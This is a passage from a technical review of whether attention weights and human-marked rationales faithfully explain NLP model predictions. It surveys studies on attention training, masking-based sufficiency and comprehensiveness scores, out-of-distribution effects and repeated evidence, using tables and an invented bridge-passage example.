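Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that such rivals are harder to find than the earlier search implied. But their results also support Jain and Wallace a good deal. On three of the four datasets, a properly trained model came within 0.02 of the original's F1, while its attention weights diverged from the original's by close to the maximum of 0.69. On diabetes, a smaller λ produced a rival that matched the original's F1 of 0.775 with a divergence of 0.41.

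The last test used a simpler network that processes each word separately. This network was given fixed attention weights and trained to predict the same labels. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
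| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better guides than equal weights on every dataset, so they were not arbitrary. The rival model's weights were worse guides than equal weights on both review datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the rival model's attention is not an equally good explanation.

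Whether the weights are a good explanation depends on what they are supposed to explain. The simple network tests whether the attended words are informative on their own, which is closer to what an annotator marks. The rival model has its own recurrent network, which may have moved information from other words to the positions it attends to. Its weights could therefore be a poor guide to which words are informative and still correctly show which vectors the model used.

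### Limits for models with many layers

In all three studies, the researchers altered a single attention layer near the output, so they could hold the vectors fixed and change only how the model averaged them. In a transformer with dozens of layers, changing the weights in an early layer also changes the vectors, and therefore the weights, in every later layer. Changing only the last layer does not undo the movement of information between positions in earlier layers. Serrano and Smith warned that earlier layers and multiple heads might behave differently.

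Ding's experiments on newer models support this. In most of those models, an outdated sentence influenced the answer through the text in between. A researcher who changed only the attention weights at the answer position would have concluded that the models had ignored the sentence. The 2019 results are therefore a poor guide to how often attention misleads in large language models. But the problem behind those results, that information has already moved between positions before it reaches the weights the researcher examines, is at least as serious in these models.

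### Training attention to match human evidence

Researchers can also make attention agree with people by training for it. The model then minimises

L = L(task) + λ · L(attention)

where L(task) is the usual loss for wrong answers, L(attention) is a penalty that grows as the weights depart from the annotation, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Training attention to match the annotation first requires converting the annotation into target weights. For the bridge passage, the simplest target gives sentences 3 and 7 a weight of 0.5 each and the rest 0. With the invented attention shares from earlier, 0.22 and 0.08 on these two sentences, cross-entropy, a common penalty, is 2.02. If both shares rose to 0.45, it would fall to 0.80. This penalty depends only on the attention weights, so the model can lower it without changing which sentences determine its answer.

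In *Less is More*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2020) used the model's behaviour to adjust the attention targets. They took the initial targets from public word lists, such as a dictionary of sentiment words, instead of annotations on each text. During training, they set the attention on each listed word to zero and lowered that word's target if the prediction barely changed. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 88.1% without attention targets to 89.3% with the word list and 90.1% with the adjusted targets. Because the adjusted targets no longer represent human judgement alone, matching them would be weaker evidence of agreement with people.

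Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked whether training of this kind makes a model rely more on the marked words. They trained a transformer to classify the sentiment of review sentences, with a penalty on the attention in its last layer. They measured agreement with human evidence by several methods, including ALTI and DecompX, which trace the contribution of each input token through all the layers. In a second version, they required attention rollout, which combines every layer's weights, to match the human marks closely.

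| AUROC against human evidence | No penalty | Penalty on last-layer attention | Rollout required to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Attention rollout | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Gradient × input | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| ALTI | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| DecompX | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| F1 of the predictions | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.1% |

With the penalty, attention went from ranking human evidence worse than chance to ranking it well, while the predictions stayed about as accurate. Among the other methods, only ALTI's results changed noticeably, and ALTI uses the last layer's weights in its calculation. The match with human evidence improved only in the last layer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that training reduced the penalty by changing attention in that layer, where the penalty applied, and that the model still used words outside the human evidence in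 the layers below.

Training can therefore make attention agree with human evidence, so this agreement may not show how a model reaches its answer. This also applies to the medical coding model whose attention Edin and colleagues trained on coders' marks. In Lehman and colleagues' study of clinical trials, pretraining the attention improved its match with the doctors' marks but hardly changed the F1 of the answers. Researchers have also trained attention to look harmless without changing a model's predictions.

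Requiring rollout to match the words people marked had a deeper effect, since every method in the table then agreed better with people. The model probably relied more on those words, but it classified less accurately, both on the original kind of text and on reviews from other sources. The words that justify a label to a reader may omit some of the information a model needs to classify accurately.

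### Random tokens as a control

Training on human evidence sometimes improves accuracy, but the evidence itself may not be the cause. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a control that earlier studies lacked. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a related model, on sentiment, hate speech and stance, with penalties based either on tokens that people had marked as evidence or on the same number of random tokens, chosen from outside the human marks where possible.

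Random tokens often helped as much as human marks. BERT trained on 500 film reviews had an F1 of 0.74 without a penalty. With a penalty, F1 was 0.81 to 0.92 for human marks and 0.80 to 0.92 for random tokens, depending on the form of the penalty. The researchers suspect that either penalty adds noise, which keeps the model from memorising its training data. To check, they trained on shuffled labels, which a model can learn only by memorising. Models without a penalty began to overfit after 70 to 100 steps, but models with a penalty did not, and their loss curves looked much the same for human marks and random tokens.

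On short review sentences, training on human marks raised the AUROC of BERT's attention from 0.49 to between 0.74 and 0.83. The AUROC of SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by hiding combinations of words, fell from 0.64 without a penalty to between 0.60 and 0.62 with one.

Human marks did have an advantage when the training data contained a strong false clue. The researchers changed the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews so that positive ones had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. They tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the clue reversed. The table gives F1 when 75% of the training reviews contained the clue. BERT was trained with a squared-error penalty and DeBERTa with an absolute-error penalty.

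| Model and test | No penalty | Human marks | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unaltered reviews | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| BERT, clue reversed | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa, unaltered reviews | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DeBERTa, clue reversed | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The random tokens never included the altered punctuation, so both penalties drew attention away from it. The extra gain with human marks must therefore come from the tokens they directed attention to. Even with this gain, BERT still followed the reversed clue almost every time. With three of the five penalties, DeBERTa did no better on reversed clues with human marks than with random tokens.

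Herrewijnen and colleagues report that SHAP scores did not change here either, although the models clearly behaved differently. An unchanged SHAP score therefore can't prove that training didn't change how the model decides.

### Whether sufficient rationales help more

Kamp and colleagues tested whether human evidence helps most when it is already sufficient for the model, using BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo on 14 versions of six datasets. They penalised attention in the last layer, which raised average F1 in 6 to 8 of the 14 versions, depending on the model. The gain was consistent across three training runs in five versions for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. BERT's largest gain was 14%, when recognising arguments on topics it had not seen in training, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

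ERASER's sufficiency score is measured here as the drop in the correct label's probability when only the marked words remain. A score near zero or below means that the marked words are enough. Datasets with lower scores did not reliably gain more from the penalty. Models tended to classify individual texts more accurately when their scores were high, meaning the marked words were less sufficient. In the task where BERT gained most from the penalty, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest.

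Some of that gap follows from the definition of the score. A score of 0.8 requires the model to give the correct label a probability of at least 0.8 on the full text, while a score of −0.8 requires a probability of at most 0.2. High-scoring texts are therefore ones the model already gets right. If a model already relies on the marked words, a penalty that directs its attention to them would add little, which would help explain the weak link with training gains.

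## Removing text to test what the answer depends on

To test whether an answer depends on a particular sentence, researchers hide that sentence, or hide everything else, and run the model again. Changing the attention weights can't test this because it leaves the text in place.

### Scores for hiding and keeping evidence

Many studies use the two ERASER scores that DeYoung and colleagues applied to attention rankings. Comprehensiveness is how far the answer's probability falls when the evidence is removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only the evidence is left. Both scores can also be computed for text that people marked.

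Suppose a model gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.90 after reading the whole bridge passage, 0.30 without sentences 3 and 7, and 0.85 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both scores are good, because lower is better for sufficiency. Either score can be negative, since removing text sometimes raises the probability the model gives its answer.

The two scores can favour different rankings. In ERASER's comparison, attention scored worse than gradients on comprehensiveness but slightly better on sufficiency for five of the seven datasets. On e-SNLI, keeping only the words with the most attention lowered the answer's probability by 0.58 on average, more than keeping only random words did (0.49). The texts in that dataset average 16 tokens, so four of the five cut-offs keep about three words or fewer. It is unclear what a model's answer to three isolated words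 shows about its answer to the full text.

### Searching for sets that are sufficient for the model

ERASER's scores rate a set of units that someone has already chosen. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search for such sets. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of units that keeps the model's score for its decision at or above a threshold when everything else is masked. Their method returns a collection of sets with no units in common, and aims to meet three conditions:

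1. Each set reaches the threshold by itself.
2. No smaller part of a set reaches it.
3. After all the sets are masked, the remaining text does not reach it.

Trying every combination is feasible for ten sentences, which have 1,024 subsets, but not for 200 tokens. The method instead masks one unit at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal lowers the score least, until nothing is left. It then restores units in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The restored units are the first set. The method masks them and repeats the search on the rest of the text. The first round takes 55 runs of the model for ten sentences and 20,100 for 200 tokens.

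This shortcut weakens the second condition. It guarantees that removing any single unit makes a set insufficient, but removing two at once might still leave a sufficient set.

The imagined model from earlier gives the designer's country of birth if the visible text identifies it and otherwise names the first country in the text. Sentence 7 is the last to be masked because it produces "Portugal" by itself. Without it the model answers "Austria", so the search stops, and the collection contains only {7}. Yet hiding sentence 3 in the full passage also changes the answer. The search misses sentence 3 because that sentence matters only for ruling out the distractor, which the search removes first. Carter and colleagues' claim that whatever is responsible for a decision must lie within the collection is therefore too strong.

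The method handles repeated evidence better. If sentence 10 also gave Marsh's birthplace, the collection would be {7} and {10}, whereas hiding either sentence alone would change nothing. But a model that needed both steps would have two sufficient sets, {3, 7} and {3, 10}, and the method would return only one of them because they share sentence 3.

A model sometimes reaches its decision even when all the text is masked. Carter and colleagues treat this as a default decision that no part of the text explains, so there is no set to find.

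### Whether human evidence is enough for a model

Carter and colleagues tested their method on a recurrent network that rated the aroma of beers from written reviews. For some reviews, an annotator had selected the sentences about aroma. Given only these sentences, the network sometimes produced about the same score and sometimes a much lower one. The less the score fell, the more the network's sufficient subsets overlapped with the annotator's selection (correlation 0.49). Many of the network's decisions therefore rested on text that a person wouldn't have chosen.

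They also compared the recurrent network with a convolutional network that performed about as well. The subsets of text that were sufficient for one network were typically insufficient for the other, so no single human annotation could have matched what both networks used. The convolutional network could rate an aroma highly from "delicious" or "very nice", neither of which mentions smell, while the recurrent network more often relied on combinations such as "complex aroma".

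*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* examined the same question across six datasets. The examples below show four ways human-selected evidence can fail to match a model's behaviour. Both columns give the fall in the answer's probability, counting any rise as zero.

| Text | What people marked | Only the marked words remain | Marked words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article about an album, with a claim about its release year | The evidence, but not the album's title | 0.995 | 0.224 |
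| Comment with two insults | One of the insults | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| "A man sits on a couch", with the claim that he is lying down | The words that conflict | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Friendly comment, classified as no attack | Nothing | 0.029 | 0.000 |

In the first example, the annotator left out something a reader also needs. In the second, the marked insult was sufficient, but removing it changed little because the other insult remained. In the third, the evidence is sufficient for a reader, but the researchers suggest that the model hadn't learned that sitting rules out lying down.

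The fourth example is a flaw in the score. The model had learned a prior that most comments are harmless, so it classified an empty text as no attack. An empty rationale therefore gets an almost perfect sufficiency score.

To correct for this, the paper measures the null difference, which is how far the answer's probability falls when the model sees no text at all. It then rescales both scores:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

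normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

The best value for both normalised scores is 1. Suppose the probability falls by 0.03 when only the evidence remains and by 0.04 when all the text is removed. The 0.03 fall looks excellent, but normalised sufficiency is only 0.25. With this correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text. However, both ratios are unstable when the null difference is close to zero.

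Human evidence was less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or a random forest in five of the six datasets. This may be partly because a more confident model's confidence can drop by more. Sufficiency also kept changing during RoBERTa's training after accuracy had levelled off, so two equally accurate versions of a model can get different scores for the same evidence.

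A lower probability does not always mean a wrong answer. On MultiRC, the probability fell somewhat when RoBERTa read only the human evidence, but its answers were more accurate than with the full text. On e-SNLI, accuracy dropped with the evidence alone, but it recovered significantly when the researchers trained the model on rationales instead of full texts. Some of the apparent insufficiency on e-SNLI therefore came from the unfamiliar form of the input rather than missing information.

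### Unusual inputs

Training on whole texts rarely exposes a model to text full of gaps. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that, as a result, the size of the fall in probability after masking reflects things people don't expect an explanation to include. They concede that the masking causes the fall, since nothing else changed.

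They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words by sentiment. To explain one of its decisions, researchers replace the word with a mask token and score the word by how much the output changes. But the training data never included a mask token, so the model's output for it depends largely on factors such as the random starting point of training. The score therefore partly reflects those factors, although readers expect it to describe what the model learned about the word.

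How researchers remove text also matters. Hase and colleagues used five methods to remove the same random tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa models. Accuracy fell least when they blocked all attention to the removed tokens or replaced them with mask tokens. Both methods keep the other words in their original positions. Cutting the tokens out, which shortens the text, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more, and replacing their vectors with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more. Researchers who cut text out may therefore find more dependence on it than those who mask it, even with the same model and evidence.

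To get the models used to gaps, the researchers added a copy of every training text with at least half of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with gaps. It also almost eliminated the difference between the removal methods.

The highest comprehensiveness that any method reached on BoolQ also fell, from 0.73 to 0.48. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that unusual inputs had inflated the earlier figure. Another possible reason is that a model that learns to give the right label when most of the evidence is missing may come to depend less on any particular piece of it.

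In *Making Document-Level Information Extraction Right for the Right Reasons*, Tang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) trained for nearly the opposite behaviour. They removed the annotated evidence from some training documents and rewarded the model for being uncertain about the answer. Both kinds of training make shortened texts more familiar to the model, but only the first teaches it to guess without the evidence. Either way, the removal scores describe the retrained model, not the original.

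The scores are also easy to manipulate because masked text differs from ordinary text. A developer can change how a model treats masked text without changing its predictions on ordinary text, which has no gaps. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* used this method to raise attention's comprehensiveness score.

Large language models are also sensitive to small edits. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that deleting a comma can change a model's output, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model relied on the removed text. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating the unaltered prompt and by hiding irrelevant text of the same length.

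### Masking in proportion to importance

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set some of the numbers in each token's vector to zero instead of removing whole tokens. A token with an importance of 0.8 keeps each number with a probability of 0.8 in their sufficiency test and 0.2 in their comprehensiveness test. This method needs no cut-off, and few tokens vanish completely.

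They judged the scores by how often each one rated a real ranking method above random importance values. Soft masking raised this from 39% to 53% for comprehensiveness and from 35% to 46% for sufficiency, while choosing at random would give 50%. Ties may have lowered the figures, because the scores count every rise in probability as zero. The test also assumes that real methods are more faithful than random values, which is not certain for every method.

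In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a bias in later soft scores, which keep or hide whole tokens at random. The test keeps more of the text for a method with higher average importance, and this can improve the method's score. Suppose one method gives four words the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares of these values. Both rank the words identically, but the test keeps half of the words on average for the first method and less than a third for the second. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's values to the same power, chosen for each method so that the test keeps the same share of the text for every method.

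Attention weights are especially prone to this bias because they add up to 1 over the whole text. In a text of 200 tokens, the average weight is 0.005, so a soft sufficiency test would hide nearly all of the text unless researchers rescale the weights.

Huang and Chan also separate two versions of the removal test. In the first, the model recomputes its attention after the change and can attend to other text. In the second, the researchers hold the attention weights at their original values, so the result mostly reflects the content of the altered tokens. The second version could help with repeated evidence, because a model that had read Marsh's birthplace from sentence 7 couldn't switch to a copy in sentence 10. But a model doesn't normally run with attention weights from a different input, so this version also tests it under unusual conditions.

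### Repeated evidence and prior knowledge

Methods that score each unit of text by the effect of removing it alone can miss repeated evidence. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes this as a structural failure. These methods can also miss evidence for an answer the model already knows, and a removal score near zero could result from either cause.

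*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to try to separate units of text that support the answer from those covered by what the model learned in training. It turns the positive scores into shares that add up to 1. With k units, it labels a unit as supporting the answer if its share is at least 1/k, and as covered by training otherwise.

The rule would fail on a bridge passage in which sentences 7 and 10 both gave Marsh's birthplace. If hiding either sentence alone had no effect, both would get a share of zero, and the rule would attribute the answer to the model's prior knowledge, which is impossible because the bridge is invented. The rule can also overstate a unit's importance, because a unit with a tiny effect gets the full share if no other unit has any effect.

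To separate the causes better, researchers can also ask the question without the passage, which shows whether the model can answer from memory, and hide both copies together, which shows whether it needs at least one of them.

Another test checks whether parts of the evidence repeat each other or work together. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* moved random words out of the human evidence, a few at a time, and recalculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If the words repeat each other, the evidence stays sufficient even after many are removed, but comprehensiveness falls quickly because any one word moved to the remaining text is enough for the answer. If the words depend on each other, the reverse happens. Evidence in the film reviews and other single-text classification tasks was mostly repetitive. In MultiRC, whose questions need several sentences, the parts mostly depended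 on each other.

### Sufficiency depends on the rest of the text

Whether a set of sentences is sufficient depends on what other text might appear around it, so even with a perfect removal method, researchers would have to choose which surrounding text to consider. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) proved a general version of this dependence in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*. If several inputs fit the same explanation but the model's output varies among them, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

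For an explanation that consists of selected units S, the relevant quantity is

p(answer | S) = Σ D(x′ | S) · p(answer | x′)

where x′ runs over the texts that contain S, and D(x′ | S) is how likely each of them is. S is sufficient if this average matches the model's output on the original text. Masking everything else is a special case in which D gives all the probability to a single text full of gaps.

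If the other sentences are always masked, the imagined model answers "Portugal" every time, so S = {7} is sufficient. If instead half of the possible passages include sentence 5, about the Austrian engineer, but don't name the designer, the model answers "Austria" for those. Then p(Portugal | S) falls to 0.5 and {7} is insufficient. The human evidence {3, 7} is sufficient under both distributions, and would be under any other unless the new text contradicted it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that all evidence is equally sensitive to the choice of distribution.

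Nguyen and colleagues choose a distribution for large language models by having the model write alternative inputs that fit its explanation. They then compare the model's answers to these inputs with its original answer. They found that explanations were generally insufficient even in this favourable setting, and that larger or more accurate models did little better.

They tested written explanations rather than attention rankings, but the same design could work for highlighted sentences. Researchers could keep the two sentences with the most attention and have the model write eight others. The result would depend on the range of sentences the model wrote. If none of them mentioned a second engineer, {7} would pass the test.

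### From agreement to dependence

Suppose a study asks a model 100 questions about different passages. For 80 of them, the sentences the model attends to most include all the annotated evidence. Masking the evidence changes the model's answer on 60 questions, including 50 of those 80.

| | Masking changes the answer | Answer stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence attended | 50 | 30 | 80 |
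| Evidence not attended | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The answer depends on the evidence in 50 of the 80 cases where attention matches the human evidence (62.5%), and in 10 of the 20 where it doesn't (50%). The rate across all 100 cases is 60%, so knowing that attention matched raises the estimate by only 2.5 percentage points. The gap between 62.5% and 50% could easily be due to chance, because the second figure comes from only 20 questions.

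A study that reported only the two totals, 80 and 60, would leave the main question open. The same totals fit very different relationships:

| Questions with both | Dependence when attended | Dependence when not attended |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 100% |
| 48 | 60% | 60% |
| 50 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 60 | 75% | 0% |

With 48, agreement reveals nothing about dependence. With 40, it even counts against it. Researchers therefore need to record both results for each question.

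Each combination has a plausible cause, which a further test can check.

| Evidence attended? | Masking changes the answer? | Possible cause | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model takes the fact from the marked text | Change the fact and see whether the answer follows |
| Yes | No | The text repeats the fact, or the model already knew it | Hide every copy, and ask without the text |
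| No | Yes | Earlier layers moved the fact to another position | Examine attention from positions between the evidence and the answer |
| No | No | The model uses other text, such as a shortcut | Hide the text that got the most attention |

The 30 questions in which the model attended to the evidence but its answer did not depend on it would be the most misleading in practice, because a user would see sensible highlights and assume that they explain the answer. Cheng and colleagues found many such cases among questions that decision models could answer without the document.

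The ten questions in which the evidence was necessary but not attended resemble Allchin's chains, where attention from the answer position to the middle record was no longer needed. The ranking missed the evidence in these questions because it covered only the last step.

Even the 50 questions with both results are inconclusive, because the gap left by masking might itself have changed the answer, and hiding an unrelated sentence might have done so just as often.

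### Agreement that rises while dependence falls

Agreement with people and dependence on the evidence can also move in opposite directions. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B tasks from e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain, with texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models had to choose a label, copy the words that supported it in the language of the text, and write a short explanation in either that language or English.

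The researchers compared these words with translated human evidence, then masked either the copied words or everything else, keeping the text the same length. Their removal scores are the share of labels that changed when the copied words were masked and the share that stayed the same when everything else was masked. In each table cell, the first number is for explanations in the language of the text and the second is for explanations in English. All rows are for Qwen.

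| Task and language | Agreement with people (F1) | Label changed without the copied words | Label kept with only the copied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Hindi | 0.42 → 0.47 | 72% → 46% | 25% → 39% |
| e-SNLI, Bengali | 0.38 → 0.51 | 49% → 42% | 40% → 45% |
| FEVER, Hindi | 0.20 → 0.24 | 58% → 10% | 33% → 61% |
| FEVER, Chinese | 0.26 → 0.20 | 93% → 50% | 12% → 39% |
| HateXplain, Bengali | 0.36 → 0.28 | 67% → 61% | 27% → 33% |

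Asking for an English explanation made the copied words less necessary and more sufficient in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.01. Agreement with people rose in 12 of the 16 combinations for e-SNLI and FEVER, but in only four of the eight for HateXplain. In one Chinese example from HateXplain, the model stopped citing the slur that had determined its answer and cited more general hostile language instead.

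Banerjee and colleagues conclude that English explanations lead models to cite words that make a good summary but matter less to the decision. Citation length can't fully explain the pattern, because both removal scores should rise and fall with the number of words cited.

However, the model might have become less sensitive to missing text when the prompt asked for English. A model that never changed its label would score 0% on the first test and 100% on the second, whatever words it cited. Masking random words of the same length in both conditions would help distinguish this explanation from theirs.

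The models chose these words themselves, so the result doesn't measure attention. But it shows that a change that brings cited evidence closer to human judgement can also make that evidence less necessary for the answer. A researcher who picks the attention heads or readout position that best match human judgement could run into the same problem.

### Why disagreement does not prove unfaithfulness

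Attention may correctly show what the model used even when it misses the evidence humans chose. For example, the convolutional network rated a beer's aroma from the word "delicious", so a ranking that put that word first would have explained the network well, though it would have matched the annotator's evidence poorly.

Annotators can also mark more text than a model needs. In an Arabic example from Banerjee and colleagues, the claim was that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. The human evidence included a sentence saying that Egypt is in North Africa, while the model copied only the words for "its capital is Cairo". Agreement between the two was 0.33, but masking the copied words changed the label.

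The invented count above can't settle such cases, because it covers only the masking of the human evidence. To find out whether attention was unfaithful on the 20 questions where it disagreed with people, the researchers would need to mask the text that got the most attention. If the answer then changed more often than after masking other text of the same length, attention would have found text the model relied on, and the disagreement would be about what counts as good evidence. If the answer didn't change, that could still be because of repeated text or prior knowledge.

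### Tests that would support the inference

Tang and colleagues check a ranking of sentences against the model before comparing it with human evidence. They add sentences in ranked order until the model repeats its original prediction with at least 80% of the original probability. They ranked the sentences with DeepLIFT, but the procedure works with any ranking. On brain scan reports and a set of relation-extraction documents, the overlap with human evidence was low for an ordinary transformer. Training on a small amount of annotated evidence improved the overlap without lowering accuracy.

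With the invented attention shares for the bridge passage, the procedure would add sentences 1, 3, 5 and 7 before the imagined model answered "Portugal". These four sentences are sufficient for both the model and a reader, but sentences 1 and 5 contribute nothing, so a selection can pass the check even when some of its sentences aren't evidence.

Passing the sufficiency test is not always impressive, either. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept whichever set best preserved the model's answer. This beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so small sets that preserve the model's answer can be easy to find even without a good method for ranking words.

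A stronger case that agreement indicates dependence would combine several results:

- The model can't answer without the text.
- Masking the attended evidence changes the answer much more often than masking other text of the same length, including when the text repeats the evidence and the researchers mask every copy.
- The attended evidence preserves the answer when other plausible text surrounds it, and random selections of the same size usually don't.
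- Changing a fact in the evidence changes the answer to match. If sentence 7 said that Marsh was born in Spain, the model should answer "Spain". This edit leaves no gap, so it largely avoids the problem of unusual inputs.
- Dependence is much more common when attention agrees with people than when it doesn't, on questions that the researchers did not use to choose the heads, readout position or cut-off.

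Suppose the answer depended on the marked text in 95% of cases where attention agreed with people and in 20% of cases where it didn't. A match on a new question of the same kind would then be good evidence that the answer depended on the marked text. These figures would apply only to that model and that kind of text. Edin and colleagues found that training runs with similar accuracy differed widely in how well attention matched people, which is a reason to repeat the tests after retraining.
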